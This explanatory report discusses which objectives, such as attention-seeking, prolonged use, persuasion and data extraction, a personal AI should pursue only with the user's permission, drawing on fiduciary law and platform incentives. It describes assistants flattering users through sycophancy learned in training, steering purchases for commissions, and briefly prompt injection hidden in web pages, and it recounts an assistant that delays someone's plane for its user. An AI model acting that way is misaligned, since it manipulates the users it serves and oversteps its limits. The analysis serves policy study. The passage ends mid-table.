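# Which objectives a personal AI should not pursue without the user's explicit permission, and how to tell whether the user, the platform or a third party benefits

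## Whom a personal AI works for and how it acquires its objectives

A personal AI, or assistant, is an AI system that advises or acts for a particular user, usually with some memory of them and access to their accounts. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned how to carry on a conversation from vast amounts of text. Until recently, these systems only responded to questions, but newer ones also work without being asked. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells one called "dot". *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's December 2026 announcement, describes dots that draw on a user's email and calendar, notice a rise in the internet bill, look for a better deal, and check out at a shop once the user has approved the purchase.

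Three parties have a stake in what an assistant does. The user asks for help and relies on it. The platform is the company that trains or runs the assistant. A third party is anyone else who gains or loses by the result, such as an advertiser, or a hotel that the assistant never mentions.

Sometimes two companies share the platform's work, with a developer training the underlying model and a deployer offering it to users. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT, but a bank that builds a budgeting assistant on OpenAI's model is only a deployer, so its customers depend on two companies, perhaps without knowing it. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that companies should be responsible for what they control. Whoever controls the training should be responsible for the objectives that go into it, and whoever controls monitoring and later revisions should be responsible for those.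 Companies that share control should also share the duties, including loyalty, which is roughly the duty to put the user's interest first.

The user deals with the assistant and seldom with the company, but the company chose every feature the user relies on and can change any of them. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) made a similar observation in *AI loyalty* about Siri, Alexa and other assistants of the time. Companies presented these products as working for the user's convenience, but could also use them to harvest data for advertising or to increase sales of particular goods.

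Since then, assistants have begun to show advertisements and make purchases. Microsoft has run advertisements and sponsored content in Copilot since 2023 (*New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*, AFP in The Straits Times, February 2026). Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys from other shops' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, in April 2025 and folded it into "Alexa for Shopping" in May 2026 (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, *Designing Loyalty*, 2026). OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT (*OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, The Decoder), and the launch followed in February (*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, The Information). By late August, the advertising business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).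 On October 21, OpenAI said that its advertising reached 89 countries and had drawn more than 100,000 advertisers so far (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Only the Free and Go plans carry advertisements (*OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, Reuters), while dots come with the more expensive plans, so for now the ChatGPT subscribers whose assistant can spend money are not the ones who see advertising. That may change, as an OpenAI spokesperson did not rule out advertisements in dots when asked in December (*OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*, Digiday).

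### Objectives and by-products

An objective is a result that someone trains, selects or instructs the assistant to produce, whereas a by-product follows from the assistant's behaviour without being its aim. If an assistant is good at sorting out delayed trains, commuters will open it more often and its weekly use will rise. This by-product is not a problem in itself, because a useful product can be expected to get more use, and the company could hardly avoid counting it.

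Engagement (time spent, messages sent, return visits) becomes an objective when a company uses it to decide what to train, ship or show. Suppose one version of an assistant settles a refund in a single message and another takes four. A company that chooses by messages sent will keep the slower version, while one that chooses by refunds settled will keep the faster. Both companies may track the same measures, so knowing that a company measures engagement is not enough to show that it pursues engagement without also knowing how it uses those measures to make decisions.

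Lange sees no conflict in optimising for signals that track benefit to the user. Satisfaction ratings measure that benefit imperfectly, and relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It can become disloyalty if the company learns that the ratings are misleading but leaves them uncorrected because fixing them would reduce engagement. On Lange's account, engagement measures that the company links to retention or revenue conflict with the user's interest from the start, because they tie the company's judgement to its own gain.

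OpenAI sets a similar limit in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarises the commitment: the company intends to optimise responses for user benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is sensible because some time on site benefits the user, such as an evening spent learning Spanish with an assistant. But it leaves open who decides which time is beneficial, and by what measure.

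### Five routes by which an objective enters

**Reward in training.** After its first training on text, a model can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of dealing with people. Developers commonly supply one through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and the developer repeatedly adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This increases predicted approval, which usually matches the user's benefit closely but sometimes departs from it. For instance, raters tend to reward agreement, so the assistant learns to agree. Lange treats this habit, called sycophancy, as a systematic product of the method, whatever the company's revenue model. Lange sees dependence on user attention as a separate reason to train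 an assistant that pleases. Training can therefore give an assistant an objective that nobody intended. Developers can also add one deliberately, for example by rewarding the assistant when the user comes back the next day.

The developer controls this route, and users cannot inspect the training data or the evaluations. Reading the answers does not help much either, because each flattering reply can look reasonable on its own.

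A company can choose between versions of an assistant by live experiment. It gives version A to one random group of users and version B to another, waits a few weeks, and keeps whichever does better on a chosen metric. Suppose that B differs only in ending each answer with an offer to do something more, and that slightly more of B's users return the following week. If the metric is return visits, the company keeps B. Over dozens of such experiments, the assistant will drift towards whatever brings people back, even though no one trained it on return visits. So even if a company truthfully says that it does not train for engagement, its assistant may still have been selected for it. The company picks the metric, and users ordinarily don't know that an experiment is under way, let alone which metric decides it.

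The **system prompt** is text that the platform places ahead of the conversation to tell the model how to behave, for example to answer only questions about gardening. It is the easiest way to give the model an objective, because the company only has to write a sentence and can change it in an afternoon. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a platform company that instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more.

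OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules and system messages come first, then messages from "developers" (companies that build on its models, called deployers here), then the user's messages. When a deployer's instructions conflict with a user's, the deployer's generally prevail. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of these higher-ranked messages and that their goals may differ from the deployer's. Even the deployer may not know what OpenAI has inserted above its text. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern other matters, such as teenage users and false premises. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other products. It encourages deployers to follow the principles it sets for its own products but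 does not require them to.

**Retrieval and ranking.** An assistant that recommends a kettle does not consider every kettle on sale. A search component fetches some candidates and puts them in order, and the model writes its answer from the top few. An objective can sit in the formula for the order. Take a simple one, with invented numbers:

score = fit to the request + *w* × commission

Kettle A has a fit of 8 and pays the platform a commission of 1; kettle B has a fit of 7 and pays 3. When the commission's weight *w* is 0, A scores 8 and B scores 7. When *w* is 0.6, B scores 8.8 and A scores 8.6, and B ranks first at any weight above 0.5. The model may then describe kettle B accurately, so someone who checked the answer for false statements would find none. Neither the model's training nor its system prompt needs to mention commissions.

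Whoever runs the search, usually the deployer or a shop whose catalogue the assistant consults, decides how much each criterion counts, and the user sees the option that ranks first. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon does not tell shoppers how its agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, and that people who delegate a task may never see the options their agent passed over. OpenAI has disclosed a little more about dots. Its spokesperson told Digiday that a dot might consider price, availability and reviews against the user's budget, but did not disclose how much each counts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either company gives weight to commercial interests, though none of this is evidence that either does.

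A cruder version restricts the options before the assistant scores them. Aguirre and colleagues raised the possibility that an assistant would only allow purchases from a particular vendor. The assistant could then rank the remaining options fairly and still always recommend that vendor.

**Outside content.** Assistants read web pages, reviews, emails and the output of other programs, and third parties write much of that material knowing that an assistant may read it. The milder practice is generative engine optimisation, the successor to search engine optimisation. Sellers design their pages so that chatbots will mention their products without paid placement. A French start-up told AFP that it had identified 90 rules for such content and had 100 clients, including the fashion brand Lacoste, according to The Straits Times. The reported techniques seem fairly innocent, such as adding a page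 of frequently asked questions or references to scientific papers. The harsher practice is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or message, hoping the model will follow them.

OpenAI's rules deal more fully with hidden commands than with flattering descriptions. Under the *Model Spec*, instructions in quoted text or in a tool's output carry no authority unless a higher instruction grants it, so an assistant that follows the rules ignores a hidden command to buy. But a flattering product page contains information rather than commands, and the assistant is supposed to use information. Tool descriptions are harder to classify. A tool is an outside program that the assistant can call, say to book a table, and the assistant learns what each tool is for from documentation in a system or developer message. Plain text in such a message normally carries the message's authority.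 If the deployer pastes in a description that a seller wrote, the seller's wording may therefore have more influence there than anything on its website.

Here the third party sets the objective and the platform decides how much to restrict it. A diligent user has the best chance of finding evidence of the objective on this route, because the pages are often public and the assistant may link to them, although hidden text is designed to go unnoticed by someone reading the page.

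Since the routes are independent, disclosing one does not reveal the others. A published system prompt, for example, would reveal neither the reward nor the ranking weights. Aguirre and colleagues asked that a system's operating criteria and goals be visible to users "and/or auditors". For training and experiments, auditors seem the realistic choice.

### Four objectives and what a default restriction does to them

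This report considers four objectives: attracting attention, prolonging use, persuasion and data extraction. An assistant seeking attention might interrupt the user's breakfast with a teaser about something they never asked to follow. To prolong use, it might give out a recipe one step per message when the whole recipe would fit on the screen. Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes, wants or chooses, as when a user asks how to replace a phone's battery and the assistant argues for buying a new phone. Data extraction means eliciting, keeping or using personal information beyond what the task needs, as when a user requests a dentist's appointment and the assistant asks about household income.

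All four can also be what a user wants. A language learner may want an assistant that nags, someone giving up smoking may want one that argues back, and a person planning for retirement has good reason to hand over their income. An outright ban would rule out these uses, so the proposal examined here is a default restriction, which forbids each objective unless the user permits it.

A default restriction resembles two other arrangements. One is a ban that nobody can waive. The *Model Spec* calls its own bans of this kind root rules, and the one against helping to build biological weapons applies even if the user consents. The other is a setting that is on until the user turns it off, such as personalised offers enabled by default. Such a setting treats the user's silence as consent, whereas a default restriction requires the company to ask first.

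It also matters who can override a default. OpenAI calls many of the rules in its document defaults, and truthfulness and objectivity are among those that only an explicit instruction from the user or the deployer can override. A deployer could, within OpenAI's usage policies, set objectivity aside in a system prompt that the user never reads. A default that the deployer can override does not restrict the deployer, so it is not a default restriction in the sense used here.

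A user can control a personal AI's actions without controlling its objectives. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents* (2026) describes how owners of a dot can specify which actions it may take alone, which need their approval and which it may never take. An owner who uses those rules to approve every purchase controls the spending, but has not agreed to let a commission influence which kettle the dot suggests, and cannot tell from the approval screen whether one did.

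## The duty of loyalty and the case for default restrictions

People who manage someone else's money, health or legal affairs, such as trustees, company directors, doctors and lawyers, are usually fiduciaries, meaning they must put that person's interests before their own. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) notes that some American courts have extended this status to friends, mortgage brokers and commercial developers of inventions. Drawing on the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, Boine describes fiduciaries as offering a service that usually requires expertise and that they can provide only if the client entrusts them with property or power. This puts the client at risk, and monitoring how the fiduciary uses that property or power would be too burdensome. For example, a widow who hires a lawyer to settle an estate could check every document herself, but that would remove most of the reason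 for hiring the lawyer.

The description fits an assistant with access to its user's email and bank card rather well. Aguirre and colleagues made the comparison in 2020. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them visible and puts the user's interests first. They thought an assistant could be more loyal than a human professional, because software has no salary or pride to protect. But the company behind it has an income to protect, so the assistant's loyalty depends largely on what that company owes the user. Lange argues in detail that the company owes the user loyalty.

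### Discretion, dependence and an implied promise

Lange starts with the company's discretion over an assistant's behaviour, memory and personality, which continues to affect the user's time, attention, mental health and capacity to decide long after the user has signed up. But discretion alone does not make anyone a fiduciary. An employer has plenty of discretion over an employee's welfare without being one.

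Users also cannot check how the company uses its discretion. They can change their personalisation settings, keep some things to themselves or stop using the assistant, but none of this protects them from a training decision they have never heard of. Leaving gets harder over time, because users give up months of history and instructions. Outside reviewers could do some of the checking, and Lange wants companies to give them access. This would help, but individual users would still depend on the reviewers' access.

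Lange draws on a doctrine under which people become fiduciaries when they undertake, openly or by implication, to act in someone else's interest and that person reasonably relies on the undertaking. A trustee gives that undertaking by accepting the post. Lange treats an AI company as giving it by designing an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user, and so invites the user to rely on it. Because the relationship's status depends on how it works in practice, a line in the terms of service denying any special duty would not normally remove that duty.

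The strength of the undertaking depends on the assistant's purpose, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long the company means them to keep using it. Opening a tool once to convert a recipe into metric units is probably not enough to create a duty of loyalty. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant easily meets the threshold once someone has used it for months, given it custom instructions and entrusted it with personal context. The company then owes loyalty and three other duties: care (competent and informed judgement), candour (telling the user what matters) and good faith (using its authority only for purposes that fit the relationship). The same four duties apply to more intimate products, but each demands more of the company.

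The undertaking to act for the user is the easiest step to doubt. An assistant's friendliness may be only a matter of presentation, and few customers believe that a cheerful salesman has promised to act for them. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) relies heavily on human-like presentation, arguing that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities when it designs an assistant to behave like a human adviser. A company might then avoid the duty by making its assistant curt. Lange's account makes this harder, because an assistant that holds ten years of someone's email invites disclosure and lasting use however coldly it writes.

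A sceptic can also object that an assistant is a product with which the user has no relationship, and that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer or a stove. Erickson answers that a hammer has a single function, whereas an assistant gives personalised guidance across most of a person's life, and that the duty would in any case fall on the companies that design and deploy the assistant. Lange adds that a purchase is a single exchange for a specified good, while the user of an assistant receives continuing support. But continuing support is weak evidence of such a duty, because a streaming service also recommends films and updates its software for years, and hardly anyone regards it as a fiduciary. An assistant differs from a streaming service because people bring it their decisions about debts, symptoms or a job offer, and its maker encourages them to.

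In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that digital service providers should count as "information fiduciaries" because of what they know about their users. His broader proposal would cover social networks and search engines. Lange's more recent account covers only assistants that people use over long periods, and leaves open whether it applies to models that people download and run on their own computers, where no company keeps control. This makes it easier to defend, but it would leave the rest of the data economy unchanged.

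### A wrong without a loss

Suppose a trustee invests an heir's money in a venture from which she personally profits, and the investment makes the heir richer. Lange uses this case to show that the trustee has still breached her duty, because she had a conflict of interest when she made the decision, regardless of how the investment turned out. The heir was entitled to a judgement he could rely on. He cannot tell whether she would have picked the venture without her stake in it, and the same motive might lead her to lose his money next year.

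American law backs this up with strict rules. Boine lists one against conflicts between the fiduciary's self-interest and the job, and another against profiting from those conflicts. A fiduciary who gains from a conflicted transaction must give up the gain, so the trustee would have to give up her profit even though the heir lost nothing.

Boine also cites an example from the privacy scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards. The retailer Target worked out which of its customers were pregnant and sent them coupons, but the women disliked discovering that the company knew. Target then hid the baby coupons among irrelevant ones, such as coupons for wine glasses and lawn mower blades, so that customers would use them without being alarmed. A claim that Target had been careless would fail because nobody was injured, and some of the women presumably saved money. Hartzog and Richards regard the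 practice as lawful but plainly disloyal, because Target used what it knew about its customers to get around their objections.

The same reasoning applies to a platform that lets commissions influence its ranking of kettles. The platform wrongs the user even if the assistant recommends the kettle they would have bought anyway. This matters because the user could seldom prove a loss. They would have to know what the assistant would have recommended without the commission, which only the platform can find out with any confidence.

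Lange is less clear about how far the prohibition goes. In one passage, Lange treats a conflict of interest as itself a breach. In others, Lange allows companies to make profits and weigh commercial factors, as long as they do not put their own interests above the user's. If having a conflicting interest were a breach, every company that sells subscriptions would be in breach, since each one gains when an unsatisfied customer forgets to cancel. The passages are most consistent if a company may have such an interest but may not let it influence decisions that affect users, and an AI's objectives are one of the main ways it would influence them.

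### Which objectives the duty restricts

Lange does not list forbidden objectives, so a default restriction has to be inferred from the duty of loyalty he describes. The restriction is that a personal AI needs the user's permission to pursue an objective when the platform, or a third party that pays the platform, can gain from it while the user loses.

A personal AI can aim to give accurate train times without permission, because the platform gains customers and the customers catch their trains. It needs permission to aim for longer sessions, because a company that sells advertising earns more when someone stays for an hour instead of five minutes, but the user may have wasted the extra time. The other objectives can also benefit the platform without benefiting the user. An interruption at breakfast can bring the platform a visit but break the user's concentration, a persuasive case for a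 new phone can earn a commission on something the user didn't need, and a question about household income can improve an advertising profile without helping with the user's dentist appointment.

The rule is worded "can gain" because users cannot show that they lost on a given occasion, and because the trustee was in the wrong whether or not a loss followed. For the same reason, the restriction applies to objectives rather than to individual answers. Lange points out that a company can correct a bad behaviour and leave the conflict intact, since the same people still hold the same interest and will make the next decision under it. A company that removes one manipulative phrase but continues to select for return visits will probably end up with another.

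The word "can" makes the rule broad. Short answers cost less to compute than long ones, so a company could also profit at the user's expense by training its assistant to be brief. Under the same rule, brevity would need the user's permission whenever its purpose was to save the company money. Attention, prolonged use, persuasion and data extraction are therefore clear cases but not a complete list, and someone has to judge how likely and how serious the user's loss must be before a restriction is worth imposing.

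Aguirre and colleagues raise a related problem for any law about loyalty. Nobody has an agreed measure of a user's "best interest", and one person's interests often conflict with each other. But they suggest separating cases where a company has failed to serve the user perfectly from cases where it is plainly disloyal, such as when its assistant makes a poor choice that earns the company a kickback. A restriction on named objectives mostly deals with the plain cases. For example, a regulator doesn't need to define a user's best interest to ask whether a company rewarded its model for keeping people online.

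Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, think that a company that calls its models too complicated for anyone to guarantee their loyalty has made a case against releasing them. This standard is too harsh for honest mistakes, which the law also forgives in human advisers. It is fair for objectives, because a company that cannot predict every answer can still decide not to reward its model for the number of messages sent. Erickson notes that law firms and medical practices manage to work under similar duties, though they could also have called them unworkable.

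Two further worries are about excessive loyalty. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user's anniversary dinner with his wife clashes with a dinner with a visiting secretary-general, so the assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Erickson considers an assistant so protective that it refuses to help someone choose a vape. Both worries would be serious if the duty required the assistant to advance the user's interests by every available means. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a loyal assistant should share its user's regard for other people, within hard limits. Erickson answers that a good adviser warns and informs but leaves the choice to the client. A default restriction avoids most of this trouble because it only prohibits the company from pursuing certain objectives.

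### Why the user can waive the duty

The law would ordinarily have let the trustee make her investment if she had told the heir about her stake and obtained his agreement. Erickson quotes a definition under which loyalty bars self-dealing "without the beneficiary's consent", where the beneficiary is the person the fiduciary serves.

The exception follows from the rule's purpose, which is to protect the heir from relying on a judgement he wrongly believes to be disinterested. Once he knows about the trustee's stake, he can discount the trustee's enthusiasm, ask someone else, or decide that the venture is worth backing anyway. If the law still forbade the deal, it would be protecting him from his own decision. Much the same applies to the language learner who wants an assistant that nags, if the learner understands the permission and gives it freely.

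Lange's duty of good faith supports the same conclusion. He imagines a company that changes its assistant to challenge users more often, believing that this is good for them. The company has no commercial motive, since it expects to lose engagement, and it announces the change beforehand and explains it. Lange still thinks that it wrongs the people who had set up the assistant to work differently, because signing up for an assistant does not mean accepting the company's idea of how to live. This objection does not apply to changes that the law or the safety of others requires. So the user's authorisation matters even when the company means well, and a rule that overrode every informed choice would be open to a similar complaint.

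If users can waive the duty, though, a company may ask why it should not get the waiver from everyone at sign-up. The economic view of fiduciary law offers some support for doing so. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are default contract terms, the ones the parties would have agreed on if they had bargained over them. On that view, loyalty has no special moral standing, and the parties can replace it like any other term. Lange declines to settle the dispute and maintains only that the company's duties go beyond what the user signed. Easterbrook and Fischel could agree, since default terms fill the gaps in what people sign, so Lange's claim does not answer the company.

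A better reply accepts Easterbrook and Fischel's premise and supposes that users and platforms did bargain over each objective. A user who knew that a commission might decide which kettle came first, and who couldn't check, would want either a promise that it wouldn't or something in return, such as a lower price. If the agreement is silent, the user has neither consented nor received anything in return, so the sensible default is to protect the user. The theory can therefore support a default restriction, though it causes a problem later over how little a company must do to obtain a waiver.

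### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

According to Lange, fiduciary doctrine requires a company without a waiver to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict, which means preventing it from influencing the company's judgement. If that also fails, the company must stop the conflicted activity.

A platform that earns commission on kettles could eliminate the conflict of interest by refusing commissions. It could try to neutralise the conflict by keeping commission data away from the people and software that rank kettles. If commissions still affected the ranking, it would have to stop recommending kettles, or at least those that earn it commission.

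Lange proposes four ways to neutralise the company's interest in engagement. The company should separate the teams responsible for engagement figures from those that design training and evaluation. Independent reviewers should check the training procedures against users' interests. The company should document its reasons whenever it puts engagement first. It should also record why it made each decision that affects users and name the people responsible.

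Lange doubts that these four measures are enough on their own. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can change how it pays the adviser or have a colleague without a stake review the recommendation. In a commercial assistant, he argues, the engagement metric is closely coupled with the target that training optimises, and the two are hard to separate with current methods. For example, whether users come back the next day partly reflects how useful the answer was and partly how well the assistant flattered them, and the developer trains on both at once. Moving the engagement team elsewhere in the company does not separate the two influences. Lange therefore makes the measures conditional on progress in engineering, and without that progress, he says, the company has to stop optimising in this way.

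He has a point about engagement, which he distinguishes from other metrics, some of them harmless, but the contrast with financial advice seems too simple. A commission can bias an adviser who sincerely believes in the product, and no one can remove that bias to see what the adviser would otherwise have said. If the commission is part of a ranking formula, an engineer can set it to zero. Neutralising third-party payments may therefore be easier in an assistant than in a person, provided that the payment enters through the formula and hasn't also influenced the training.

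Aguirre and colleagues prefer to eliminate the conflict through the business model. They argue that it disappears if revenue depends on people using the assistant rather than on what the assistant does. They suggest selling it by subscription or building its cost into the price of a device, as Apple could with Siri and the iPhone. This deals with commissions but not with retention, because a company that lives on subscriptions still wants customers to renew and might train its assistant to be hard to leave. Boine sees another gap in proposals to make people pay for loyalty: the payer and the person affected may differ. A hospital may pay for a system that helps its doctors decide on treatment, while the patient pays nothing and has the most to lose.

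Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known criticism of information fiduciaries in 2019, and much of it bears on whether such duties can restrain a company whose income depends on a conflict of interest with its users. Lange sums up the objections to Balkin's approach as structural conflict, the difficulty of enforcing it at scale, and the danger that the word "fiduciary" will crowd out stronger measures.

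The structural problem has two parts. The first is that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that in healthcare and finance, duties to patients and clients exist alongside duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. The second is the business model. The medical comparison helps less here, because clinics do not usually make their money by selling access to their patients' attention. Aguirre and colleagues largely agree with the critics about business models. They report the complaint that Balkin's model condones targeted advertising, and demand that loyal AI change how companies earn their money. Lange's last remedy has the same effect, since it requires a company to stop if it can neither remove nor neutralise the conflict. Without that remedy, the objection would apply in full to a duty of loyalty.

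Lange responds to the concern about crowding out by offering his account as a complement to regulation and competition policy. He also admits that companies may adopt his measures for show and leave the conflict unresolved. That is a prediction about politics, which arguments about fiduciaries cannot refute. Enforcement is a more tractable problem, and the legislative proposals try to address it.

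### Who pays if advertisers don't

Advertising lets people use an assistant without paying for it. If loyalty forced companies to give up advertising, people who cannot afford a subscription might get a weaker assistant or none. On this objection, the company does have a conflict of interest, but users may not be better off without it. Aguirre and colleagues have a similar worry, that companies might offer loyal assistants mainly to people who can pay and so widen the gap between rich and poor.

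Their worry also supports restrictions. If advertising compromises the advice, poorer people who rely on free access get the less loyal adviser, and an expensive mistake hurts them more. The objection is strongest for advertisements that do not affect the answer, such as a labelled box beside it. A default restriction on objectives allows those as long as the company keeps them from influencing what the assistant recommends, how long it keeps the user talking and what it asks about the user. The objection is weaker for paid influence over the advice itself, because the company is then in effect charging users in a way they cannot see.

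The restriction may still cost money, because advertisers probably pay less for an ad box that the assistant neither promotes nor personalises. The platform has to recover the difference from someone. It could bundle the assistant with a phone, but people who can't afford a subscription may not buy expensive phones either. Users could also waive the restriction, agreeing to be influenced in exchange for a free service, but someone with no other way of getting an assistant is not choosing very freely. Aguirre and colleagues do not estimate how many people would lose access under each arrangement.

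### From moral duty to statute

Lange means his account to guide how companies organise themselves, not to give individual users a way to sue. Those who want an enforceable duty often turn to agency law, which governs people who act for others. Owens and Law point to its rules for estate agents, under which nobody can represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. They want AI agents to meet the same standard.

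In an August 2026 brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), Genasci Smith and colleagues explain why existing law does not by itself create a duty of loyalty. The assistant cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. It has no legal personality and no assets from which to pay damages. Courts are also unlikely to treat the company as the user's agent, because agency requires the principal, here the user, to directly control what the agent does, and users have no such control over the company. They conclude that agency law can serve as a template for the duty, but that legislators or regulators would have to impose it.

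Their duty would bind both developer and deployer, and it would contain four obligations:

- Companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
- They could not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the user's interests. The brief gives the example of a travel agent that books a dearer affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones.
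- They would need informed consent to use data from the interaction for anything except the user's instructions.
- They would need the user's active consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions, for instance in financial services.

Disclosure is only part of the scheme because, in the authors' view, it leaves the underlying conflict unresolved.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a narrow duty of loyalty. It would apply only when an agent acts with authority that a user has delegated, and only within the limits of that task. Their model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the American pensions law, under which a firm is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The same firm can manage a pension fund as a fiduciary and rent out office space as an ordinary business. Similarly, a company whose agent books a hotel would owe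 the user loyalty in choosing the hotel, but not when its assistant prolongs a chat that evening. They would start with sectors that governments already regulate, such as healthcare and finance.

This limit makes the duty easier to draft and to accept, but it leaves out much of what worries Lange, whose main cases are advice, companionship and long use, with or without delegation. The Stanford proposal clearly covers steered purchases, but it mostly leaves out attention-seeking, prolonged use, and persuasion that ends with the user buying the thing in person.

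Genasci Smith and colleagues concede much of what critics of information fiduciaries say about enforcement. Users rarely notice when an agent steers them, and the loss on a single booking is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. They therefore also want public authorities to act, chiefly the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

A bill before the US Senate would do part of this. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it was then pending before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, Warner will have to reintroduce it.

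The June text, Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. The platforms would have to admit these agents on fair terms, and companies offering them would have to register with the FTC. In return, an agent could not manage a user's affairs in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It also could not cause reasonably foreseeable harm, depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations, or pass on its authority without specific and revocable permission. It would have to act with ordinary care and keep records that the user can inspect. The draft forbids using the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

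Warner's office described the bill as requiring agents to act in users' best interests (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026), but the June draft is weaker. Its main prohibition applies only where the user suffers a detriment, so the trustee whose investment succeeded would not have broken it. Read literally, the prohibition also covers only benefits to the agent, which the draft defines as software, not benefits to the company that runs it or to a seller who pays. The provisions on foreseeable harm and reasonable expectations would probably cover most paid steering, but a court would have to interpret them that way.

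The draft is stricter than ordinary fiduciary law in that nobody may waive the duties by contract, terms of service or "by any form of user consent". Davis Wright Tremaine describes the duties in the introduced bill as non-waivable too. The firm expects the duties to strain business models that rely on behavioural advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees, which the June text expressly allows.

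In the terms used here, that makes the bill a ban rather than a default restriction. The language learner could probably keep the nagging, since an agent that nags on request is following directions and does its user no harm. But some people would happily let an agent use their emails for advertising in return for a free service. A default restriction would let them make that trade if they understood it, and the bill would not. The bill would protect users from waivers they click through at sign-up, but it would also prevent some of them from making a trade they wanted.

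## Engagement and attention as objectives

Engagement measures how much people use an assistant, not whether they like using it (satisfaction) or whether it makes them better off (benefit). Someone who spends forty minutes getting an assistant to repair a spreadsheet counts as highly engaged and may be furious, but has benefited if the spreadsheet now works. Someone else might spend forty minutes enjoying the assistant's praise for a hopeless business plan, then lose their savings on it.

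Attention is what the user's mind is on, and an assistant can take it up while adding little to measured usage. Dismissing a notification takes two seconds, but the user may lose their train of thought. When assistants only answered questions, users chose when to attend to them. Assistants that work unasked, such as dots, can start the exchange themselves, and sometimes they should, as when a traveller would want to know at once that their flight has changed gates.

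A gate change is worth an interruption because the news would be useless an hour later, and the traveller can act on it without opening the app. A message that the assistant has found "something interesting" about the trip could wait until the next conversation, and the assistant leaves out what it found so that the user has to open the app. A company that chooses notifications by how many people open the app will prefer the second message.

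### Three kinds of metric

A travel assistant illustrates Lange's distinction between metrics. The company behind it could measure whether travellers arrived on time and paid the agreed price, which tracks their benefit. It could instead ask for a rating after each booking, but travellers would give it before they had seen the hotel. Lange treats reliance on such an imperfect proxy as initially a matter of care rather than loyalty.

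The company could instead measure how many travellers come back the next month, where each return brings in advertising or subscription revenue. Only this kind of metric creates a conflict of interest by itself, because the company earns more when the figure rises, whether travellers return because the last trip went well or because the teasers worked.

A metric such as return visits can be harmless for one operator and create a conflict of interest for another. A public library that offers a free assistant earns nothing from a return visit, though it may cite the number of visits when it applies for funding.

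### Why use can rise while welfare falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with the example of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips to please the guest who emptied it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping someone would take them away.

Their model gives each user two decision-makers. System 1 acts on impulse, while system 2 thinks ahead. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to visit in the first place, knowing roughly what system 1 will do. The model needs four quantities:

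- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- *W* is what the user would have gained by spending the time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

System 2 gets what it came for in the first 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each worth *v* − *W* once the lost time is subtracted. System 1 may then hold the user for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, which give system 2 nothing and cost *W* each. Adding these up gives:

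items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 3 and *q* is 0.5, and that the company gradually makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
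| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none, because the user quits | 0 |

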